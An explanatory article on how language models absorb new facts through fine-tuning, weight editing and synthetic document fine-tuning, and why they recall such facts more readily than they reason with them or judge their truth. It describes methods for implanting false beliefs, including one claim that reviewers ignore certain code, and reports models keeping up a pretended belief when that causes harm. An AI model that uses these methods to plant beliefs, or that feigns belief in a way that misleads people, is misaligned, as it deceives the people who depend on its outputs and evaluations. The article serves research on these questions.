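# Why language models learn new facts more easily than they learn to reason about which facts are true

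## What is the difference between knowing a fact, using it and judging whether it is true?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Training it to do this on a very large body of writing teaches it grammar, style and many facts about the world. Developers can add new claims later with a little more training. The model will then usually repeat a new claim on request, whether it is true or false. The model is much less reliable at working out what follows from the claim, dropping older claims that conflict with it, and detecting that it is false.

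The best models of late 2026 reason very well in many fields, including research mathematics. But they have trouble with facts they must recall from training, rather than facts they are given, and with claims that no calculation can settle.

### How a language model learns from text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how models are trained. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss at that position is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses in its calculations, to reduce the average loss.

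Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", about an invented woman. If the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.01, its loss on that word is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, or even whether she exists. Training on a sentence that said she was a citizen of Peru would adjust the model in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this kind of training has no way to enforce the truth of what a model generates. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer, but those preferences are only an indirect guide to truth.

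Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, say there are usually 12 to 96 layers or more; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. At every layer the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds to this vector, using both the vectors of earlier tokens and a further calculation on the token's own vector. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's vector at the last token. Information therefore moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. If the network computes an intermediate result only near the top of the stack, the lower layers cannot use it in the same pass.

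A model can get around this by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. The model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. When the late layers produce an intermediate result, the model can write it out as text, which the early layers then process in the steps that follow.

A model can be given a fact through its prompt or through its weights. Researchers say that a model has a fact "in context" when the fact is in the prompt. Prompting changes the model's hidden states but not its weights, so the model loses the fact when the prompt is removed. Developers most often change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Many developers do this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weight matrices and add to each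 one the product of two much smaller matrices, which they train. After fine-tuning, the prompt need not contain the fact, but the model then has to produce it from its weights.

### One new fact and four questions

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) illustrates the problem with a change in Lena Hart's citizenship. Suppose a model learned in earlier training that Hart is a citizen of Norway, and a developer now fine-tunes it on a handful of sentences that describe her as a citizen of Japan. Four questions reveal different things.

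| Question | What it tests | Good answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of? | Recall | Japan | Rare after enough training |
| Who heads the government of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of? | Use | Japan's prime minister | Norway's prime minister, or just "Japan" |
| Is Lena Hart a citizen of Norway? | Giving up an old claim | No, if she has only one citizenship | Yes |
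| Is it true that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan? | Judgement | Depends on the evidence | Yes, whatever the evidence |

Recall means stating a learned fact when asked for it directly. Use means answering a question whose answer follows from that fact combined with others. Judgement means deciding whether a claim is true by checking it against other knowledge or evidence.

The question about the head of government is a two-hop question, with one hop from Hart to Japan and another from Japan to its prime minister. Japan is the bridge entity, which joins the two facts but does not appear in the question. The model very probably learned who governs Japan long before it learned about Lena Hart, so only the first hop is new.

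The question about Norway requires the model both to use a fact and to judge whether a claim is true. To conclude that Hart is no longer Norwegian, the model must combine the new sentence with the premise that she holds only one citizenship. It must also reject a claim that its earlier training supported.

The last question is difficult because the fine-tuning sentences are poor evidence for their own truth. A developer wrote them and could have written different ones. A careful answer would rely on independent evidence, such as an official record in the prompt, or state that there is none. For other claims, a model has much more evidence to use. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance contradicts a great deal of the physics in its earlier training data.

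### Entailment, consistency and closure

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if they are. The premises themselves may be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains, so a model can reason correctly from a false statement. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses nonsense words to test this kind of reasoning. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" entail that all troff are yomp, whatever the words mean.

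Claims are consistent when they could all be true together. "Hart is a citizen of Japan", "Hart is a citizen of Norway" and "Hart has exactly one citizenship" are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. Working out which takes evidence, or at least some view about which source to trust, so judgement here needs more than skill at inference. Claims can also be consistent without being true, as they can be in a novel.

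A set of claims is deductively closed if it contains everything that its members entail. No person's beliefs are deductively closed, because any set of claims has infinitely many consequences, and it would be unreasonable to expect this of a model. It is fairer to expect a model that can state two premises to also get a one-step consequence right when asked, but models often fail to do this.

### Why one ability does not bring the others

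Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts such as Hart's citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and before the change they already knew 86–91% of the second hops. A model that could freely combine the facts it can state should get more than 80% of the two-hop questions right. With plain fine-tuning, the models got about 30% right. Many of the wrong answers gave only the bridge entity, such as "Japan" when the question asked for the name of a head of state.

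Part of that shortfall is unrelated to the facts being new. On the same chains with the original facts, the models answered only 51–55% correctly without a chain of thought. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, shows a similar limit. When a model had to reply at once, it correctly answered only about 60% of the questions whose steps it had all got right separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this difficulty the compositionality gap, a term it traces to Press and colleagues (2023). Fine-tuning accounts for the further drop from a little over 50% to about 30%.

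The difference can be even larger when the facts are entirely new to the model. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts from biomedical and academic databases. They define the "Knowing–Using Gap" as recall accuracy minus accuracy on questions that require the facts, both measured at the end of training. Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.996 on recall of the biomedical facts and 0.124 on two-hop questions, a gap of 0.87.

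Models that fail to use a newly learned fact still seem able to make the inference it requires. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models recalled invented facts perfectly after fine-tuning. On questions that required combining two facts, they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out a chain of thought. Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on facts with putting them in its prompt. The model saw the names of fictional celebrities, each followed by a description, and then had to give the name that matched a description. Accuracy was close to zero after plain fine-tuning and nearly perfect when the same texts were in the prompt. Most of these measurements come from models of up to 14 billion parameters or from older commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the exact figures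 may not carry over to today's largest models.

A model can also use a claim without judging whether it is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that all took some false claim for granted, for example that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). They then set tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned, such as writing the code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models' responses were mostly consistent with the false claim, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles lowered the rate of false answers only slightly.

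These models did more with their new facts than Shi's, which could not get from Hart to a head of state, but the training texts were very different. Slocum and colleagues built their documents around a detailed description of a world in which the claim held, with supporting reasons and likely consequences, so some of what looks like inference may be recall of things the documents spelled out. Estimating a budget also lets a model work through the problem in writing.

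A language model can apply a false claim even when it still has the knowledge to recognise that the claim is false. After researchers trained one model on an inverse-cube law of gravity, it applied that law in physics problems. But when they gave it a passage containing the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error. With subtler falsehoods, the models usually missed the error even when asked to look for one.

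A model can pass a true-or-false test on a fact that it cannot state. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could supply it. Commercial models show the same pattern on poorly documented facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

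Davidson and colleagues call this verification and compare it to recognition in human memory, as when someone picks out a name from a list. Verification requires less than judging whether a claim is true. A model can check a claim about an invented disease only against the sentences that taught it the claim, so a "yes" shows little more than familiarity. The researchers' next experiment supports this. They changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version alone. The models then gave only the new answer to open questions but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked yes-or-no questions. For example, a model trained this way would confirm that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan and, when asked separately, that she is a citizen of Norway.

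### Two gaps, perhaps with two causes

A model has a gap between recall and use when it can state a fact from its weights but cannot answer questions that need the fact as a premise. Two comparisons help to measure this gap fairly. The same model's score on similar questions about facts from its original training shows how much of the difficulty is general rather than specific to new facts. Its score when the new fact is included in the prompt shows whether it can do the inference at all.

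Measuring the gap between recall and judgement requires a test that includes false claims as well as true ones. If a model has learned 50 true claims and 50 false ones, can recite all 100 and calls them all true, its recall is perfect but it has not distinguished true from false. It would still score full marks on a test containing only true claims. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that always says yes scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

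The evidence so far suggests that no single defect, such as poor reasoning, explains both why models fail to use facts they know and why they fail to judge whether those facts are true. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained were good at applying their false facts and bad at rejecting them. Putting a fact in the prompt, or letting the model write out its steps, helps the model use the fact considerably. Neither helps it detect a false claim when it has no independent information to compare the claim with. The failure to use a fact seems to come from difficulty getting the stored fact to the calculation that needs it. The failure to judge truth also depends on what training rewards and on what else the model can check a claim against. A model can check a mathematical proof line by line, but it can't establish Lena Hart's citizenship just by thinking longer.

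## How is a new fact put into a model, and how much training does it take?

Developers have three main ways to put a new fact into a model's weights. They can fine-tune the model on a few sentences that state the fact, calculate and apply a change to a small part of the weights, or fine-tune the model on thousands of documents that take the fact for granted. A model will repeat a fact after very little training, but will apply it widely only after training on millions of tokens.

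### Fine-tuning on a sentence and its paraphrases

In the simplest method, a developer writes the fact as a sentence, adds a few rewordings and trains the model until it gives the right words a high probability. A handful of sentences about each fact was enough for Shi's models to recall it almost perfectly.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) put false statements one at a time into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The statements came from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements they had built, which includes the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They compared plain fine-tuning with their own editing method, ROME.

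| Method | Trained statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is a lenient test, because the model doesn't have to produce the new answer. The last column shows how often the correct answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

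Plain fine-tuning taught the model the statement and its paraphrases, but the model then ranked the new answer higher for most of the neighbouring subjects too. Capping the weight changes protected the neighbouring subjects, but the new fact carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. One sentence about Curie doesn't specify how far the change should extend, so that depends on the training method.

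### Facts that are new to the model

Models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts they already partly know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and labelled a fact "Unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question-answer sets with different proportions of Unknown facts.

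The model performed best on separate questions after 5–10 passes through the training set. By then it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The researchers trained for 50 passes to make sure it learned everything.

This extra training damaged what the model already knew. When the training set held only Unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues count such errors as hallucinations, since the model gives a wrong answer to something it used to know. A simple equation fitted their results well:

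accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are fractions of the whole training set. Learning the Unknown facts therefore hurt about as much as learning the known ones helped.

Later work suggests that the mixture of facts matters more than the number of new ones. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these attributes, but for one attribute, they asked only about people the model hadn't been taught about. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had been taught about. Even a little new material severely reduced accuracy when every example of the attribute was new,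 but accuracy fell much more slowly when some familiar examples remained.

After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it produced an answer. Dang and colleagues could repair much of the damage by adding a small number of known facts late in training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals damaged what a model knew about earlier ones faster than the model learned the new facts, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped. The two results may differ partly because of when the old facts were added.

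### Editing a weight matrix

Knowledge editing replaces most of this training with a calculation. The best-known methods locate the weights that matter most for a fact, then edit them.

To locate the weights, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which ones made the model answer "Seattle" again. Apart from states just before the answer, the most effective were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token's vector separately.

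A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first helps turn the token's hidden state into a vector k. The second, W, multiplies k to give a vector v = Wk, which the network adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v carries what the model has stored about it. A single matrix can hold many such pairs, at least approximately.

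ROME, which is short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one pair in three steps:

1. The editor finds the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the vectors k that result.
2. The editor searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer when v replaces the block's normal output. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "Pierre Curie is a", so that the rest of what it associates with Curie stays the same.
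3. The editor replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk = v, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The vector Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value W currently returns, divided by a number chosen so that the edited matrix returns exactly the desired value. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records which directions are most common among the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect in those directions. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

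### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0), and the editor wants W to return (0, 1) for that key.

The matrix currently returns (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that matrix to the identity matrix gives Ŵ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

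| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edited key returns the new value, and the key at right angles to it still returns its old value. The third key has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited one, so its value moves by 0.6 × (−1, 1). If that key belonged to another physicist, the edit would have changed what the model had stored about him. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but a model stores a very large number of facts, so many of its keys overlap.

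*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that protects existing facts. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component, called the null space of the keys. It then restricts the edit to those directions. If K₀ holds the protected keys and Δ is the restricted change, then ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ and the protected keys return the same values as before. Two further terms in the calculation keep the change small and preserve facts added by earlier edits.

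In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor wants to protect the key (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the term that keeps the change small, the solution is a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the editor wanted, and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But it sends (0, 1), which the ROME edit left unchanged, to (0.75, 0.25). If the editor protected that key as well, there would be no direction left to change, so the edit would be impossible.

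### Thousands of edits

Large models have much more room for edits, but it still seems to run out. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, in batches. The model then preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited statements, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that handles many facts at once. However, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The method guarantees protection only for the sampled keys, and only approximately, because it also uses directions in which those keys have a small component.

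Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, all four models rated the new answer more likely than the old one only 48–49% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a measurement error. On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, the method had already failed at 2,000 edits, probably because their layers are built differently.

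The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even when their scores were nearly perfect. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused this. Either way, a test that compares the probabilities of two answers can miss a serious fault in the model.

These methods also require each fact to be written as a subject, a relation and an object. ROME needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A claim about how gravity works is harder to express in this form. When Slocum and colleagues broke such claims into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, the model often learned one aspect of a claim without the rest.

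### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is better suited to complicated claims. The method had already served in earlier safety research when Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described and tested it in detail at the AI company Anthropic. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a long description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a list of key facts from it.
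2. For each key fact, a language model suggests types of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article.
3. The language model turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It then criticises and rewrites each document to make it realistic and consistent with the universe context.
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents, usually 40,000 of them in a single pass, as if they were ordinary training text.

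Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a drastic difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without seeing the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting still helped, but less. Consistency seems to matter more than realism, since the rewritten documents looked less realistic than the drafts but worked better.

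The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models on three groups of false claims. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that President Trump had announced a $5 billion "Gateway" project (he had announced the $500 billion Stargate project). The second concerned earlier events, such as the claim that a judge had upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, when she had struck it down. The third contained egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

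They used four measures. Two were multiple-choice tests, one on details of the false claim and one that offered the true and false versions side by side. The third was an open question about the topic. The fourth and hardest gave the model descriptions of both the true and the false world and required it to reason about which was more likely to be real. In all three groups, the fine-tuned models chose false answers more often than before and usually gave false answers to open questions. On the hardest test, they chose the false world steadily less often as the claims became less plausible, and they often identified the most egregious claims as false. More capable models were no more resistant to the false claims. On the egregious ones, results were roughly the same for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models.

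It is less clear what these scores measure. Wang and colleagues found that putting the false description in the prompt, with no training, worked at least as well as SDF for the plausible claims. An independent researcher repeated their procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 10,000 documents and a false claim about honey spoiling, and got broadly similar results. The researcher then told the original model to pretend the claim was true, and it scored 100% on all four measures.

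A model can therefore score highly by pretending to believe a claim. The researcher tried to design a test that would expose pretence, in which users planned to drink bleach because of a false claim that it was a good sports drink. The researcher expected a model trained to avoid harm to stop pretending. The test was largely inconclusive, because models sometimes keep up a role even when the result is harmful. The objection is weaker for SDF itself, where nothing in the prompt asks the model to pretend. Still, these four measures alone can't show that one method changes a model more deeply than another.

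### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model typically began to answer in line with a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Scores on direct questions were high by 10,000 documents for the more plausible claims, but were still rising beyond that for egregious ones.

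This is a lot of text for one claim, but writing 40,000 documents cost only about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. Developers can also use fewer documents and repeat them. When the amount of training stayed the same, this did little harm for plausible claims. But for the claim that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain kind of comment, the score on open questions dropped from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents replaced the 40,000.

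The variety of the documents affects what the model can do with the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. For direct questions, paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as a varied collection, but variety made a large difference in tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, found something similar with invented events. Models learned to answer questions about them better from varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts, than from structured lists of the same facts. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the lists contained less text and the models saw it more often. Still, a concise list that would suit a human student seems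 to be a poor way to teach a language model.

The final change to the weights can be very simple. Slocum and colleagues got strong results with adapters that added only a rank-one matrix to each weight matrix they changed. ROME makes the same kind of change to a single weight matrix. The rank-one adapters needed ten passes through the documents, while larger adapters needed one.

More recent practice uses similar amounts of text. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research (2026) describes good results with about 9,600 longer documents, or 20.5 million tokens. In several of its experiments, three passes through a smaller set worked best. It was hard to make the documents varied, and at one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared in them 439,000 times.

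The biggest difficulty at Apollo Research was that models could state a claim when asked but did not use it in later tasks. Slocum and colleagues had put a special tag at the start of each document and mixed in ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Apollo's researchers dropped the tag, and sometimes the web pages too, so that the claim would come up more often. They also wrote documents that closely resembled the final task. This helped, but it makes success on the task weaker evidence that the model can apply the claim in new settings. One side effect of the training was that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b ended 2–10% of its answers with random text.

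### Why the methods work equally well for falsehoods

None of these methods checks the claim against the world. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as earlier training, and that loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. In ROME, the editor chooses the new answer, and the formula is the same whatever the answer is. In the worked example, the value (0, 1) could stand for "physics" or "medicine" without changing the arithmetic. In SDF, the rewriting step compares each document with the universe context, which may be false. Wang and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about true recent events, and the models learned the events about as well as from the same amount of real news text.

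A model could in principle learn more from documents that look reliable, which would give true claims an indirect advantage. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of sources made no difference to how well the model took up the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced uptake somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is uncertain.

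A claim's plausibility to the model before training matters much more. Across 24 false claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answers explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked on most measures. Earlier training protects well-documented truths such as the law of gravity by making the alternatives improbable, but it doesn't protect facts about recent events in this way. Wang and colleagues had picked surprising news stories, and the false versions were sometimes more plausible to the original models than what had really happened.

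Models can also retain implausible claims long after learning them. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted different kinds of statements into a model's training data, then continued training it on other text. The model retained statements that conflicted with common knowledge for tens of thousands of training steps, but forgot unremarkable statements much sooner.

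## How much can a model do with a fact once it can state it?

A model that can state a new fact often can't answer questions that depend on it, especially if it has to reply immediately. Models do fairly well when the right answer is a word they learned to say in training, but badly when the new fact is only a step towards a different answer.

### Two benchmarks for edited facts

Most tests of the gap between stating a fact and using it go back to two benchmarks for knowledge editing. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, with questions that require a chain of facts, at least one of which has been edited. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer to the question of who is married to the British prime minister. Models edited with the methods of the time recalled the edited facts accurately but failed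 badly on the chained questions. The researchers got much better results by leaving the model's weights unchanged, storing the new facts separately, and prompting the model repeatedly to build an answer consistent with them.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, pairs about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. One edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team. A model should then change answers that depend on the team, such as which league he plays in, but not its answers about his nationality. The main editing methods failed to make consistent changes. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt got the best scores.

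Newer editing methods have not closed the gap. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 3,000 MQuAKE edits, using questions that require combining two to four facts. One of these methods, CaKE, fine-tunes a model on practice questions that another language model has written about each new fact.

| Model | Method | Direct questions | Chained questions |
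|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-J | CaKE | 85.3% | 56.3% |

These models are small and date from 2019 and 2021. They often failed to recall the edited fact, so poor recall explains part of the shortfall on chained questions. Longer chains were not always harder. With CaKE, GPT-J answered 47% of the three-hop questions and 63% of the four-hop ones, which suggests that the kind of question matters at least as much as the number of steps.

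Results on somewhat newer models distinguish recall from use more clearly. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that ROME edits succeeded about 99% of the time on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Portability, a standard measure of whether an edit carries over to related questions, was only 58% and 56% respectively. The unedited models already scored 22% on portability, so the edits added about 35 points.

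An edit can also correctly change a model's answers about related facts without any inference. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but it also began to give wrong answers for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit correctly updated more facts than the average method, but it also caused more of these wrong answers. If an edit disturbs most of what a model has stored about a subject, some of the changes will be correct by luck or by simple association.

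### How a benchmark can hide the gap

The position of the new fact in the chain makes a large difference. Suppose a model has just learned that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, and already knew that she wrote a certain novel. Two questions both require two hops:

- Who heads the government of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?
- Which country is the author of the novel a citizen of?

The answer to the question about the government is the name of Japan's prime minister, which never appeared in the fine-tuning sentences, but the answer to the question about the novel is "Japan", which fine-tuning trained the model to produce. A model that now says "Japan" too readily when asked about citizenship will get the novel question right without working out who the author is.

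Most MQuAKE questions are of the easier kind. Shi found that the answer was the newly trained word in 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning scored 81–89% on such questions and about 30% on those where the new fact was only a bridge to the answer. A model that scored 81% on the 241 easier cases and 30% on the other 59 would score 71% overall, which is the respectable-looking score Shi reports for plain fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B.

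Some evidence suggests that these correct answers come more from a bias towards the trained word than from reasoning. After plain fine-tuning, Shi's three models still correctly answered only 26–42% of the questions they had previously got right about the same relation and other subjects. In the example, a model that learned Hart's citizenship would then get many other people's citizenship wrong. The scores don't show how often the wrong answer was the trained word, but a general bias towards that word would produce this pattern.

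A mixed score can also rank methods wrongly. On Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE raised the overall score from 71% to 75%, but on questions where the new fact was only a bridge, it scored 27%, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Across the three models, AlphaEdit scored 46–53% on the bridge questions, far more than plain fine-tuning, but only 10–19% overall. Its edits depend on the subject's name and had little effect on questions that didn't contain it, such as the one about the novel, which never names Hart. Models edited with AlphaEdit got only 2–12% of such questions right. ROME ties its edits to the subject's name in the same way, which may partly explain its low scores in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

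RippleEdits also mixes the two kinds of question, although it labels them separately. On the questions where the new fact is only a bridge, the three models scored 29–31% with CaKE. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) splits MQuAKE in a similar way, testing GPT-J on 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first hop and, separately, on 359 in which it is the second. For each question, it also checks whether the model can recall the edited hop and the unedited one, to distinguish failures to combine facts from failures to recall them.

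Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Shi's main scores count an answer as correct if it contains the right name anywhere. Under a stricter rule that rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, the models' accuracy on chains of their original facts fell from just over 50% to 30–37%. None of the existing methods in the main comparison scored above 27% on the new facts.

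### Chaining and intersection

Dai and colleagues first checked that the models didn't already know the biomedical and academic facts. Before training, six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered only 4–6% of the direct questions about these facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the direct questions and tested them on two kinds of held-out question.

To answer a chaining question, the model must first find a bridge entity. In one example, the model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo, and the answer was mecasermin.

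An intersection question asks what two things have in common. The model learned that the protein ALB is a carrier for the drug acitretin, and also for propiolactone. It also learned a distracting fact, that tinnitus is a side effect of acitretin. The test question asked for a protein that carries both drugs.

The table shows accuracy after the models had learned 1,000 facts together, over 50 passes through the training data. An answer counted only if it matched a correct answer exactly.

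| Model | Recall, biomedical | Chaining, biomedical | Intersection, biomedical | Chaining, academic | Intersection, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 79.8% | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% | 6.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 87.4% | 8.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 81.5% | 6.4% | 98.2% |
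| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 79.5% | 7.2% | 98.2% |

The models recalled 97–99% of the academic facts, but each answered fewer than a fifth of the chaining questions correctly.

Intersection questions are easier for the same reason as the question about the novel. The model learned in training to answer "ALB" for both acitretin and propiolactone, so when either name appears with the word "carrier", it can give its memorised answer and be right. It does need to do some filtering, because a drug can have several carriers and the distracting facts include other possible answers, but it never has to use one retrieved fact to look up another. In the chaining example, by contrast, the model learned to output "mecasermin" when it saw the name IGFBP3, which the test question leaves out.

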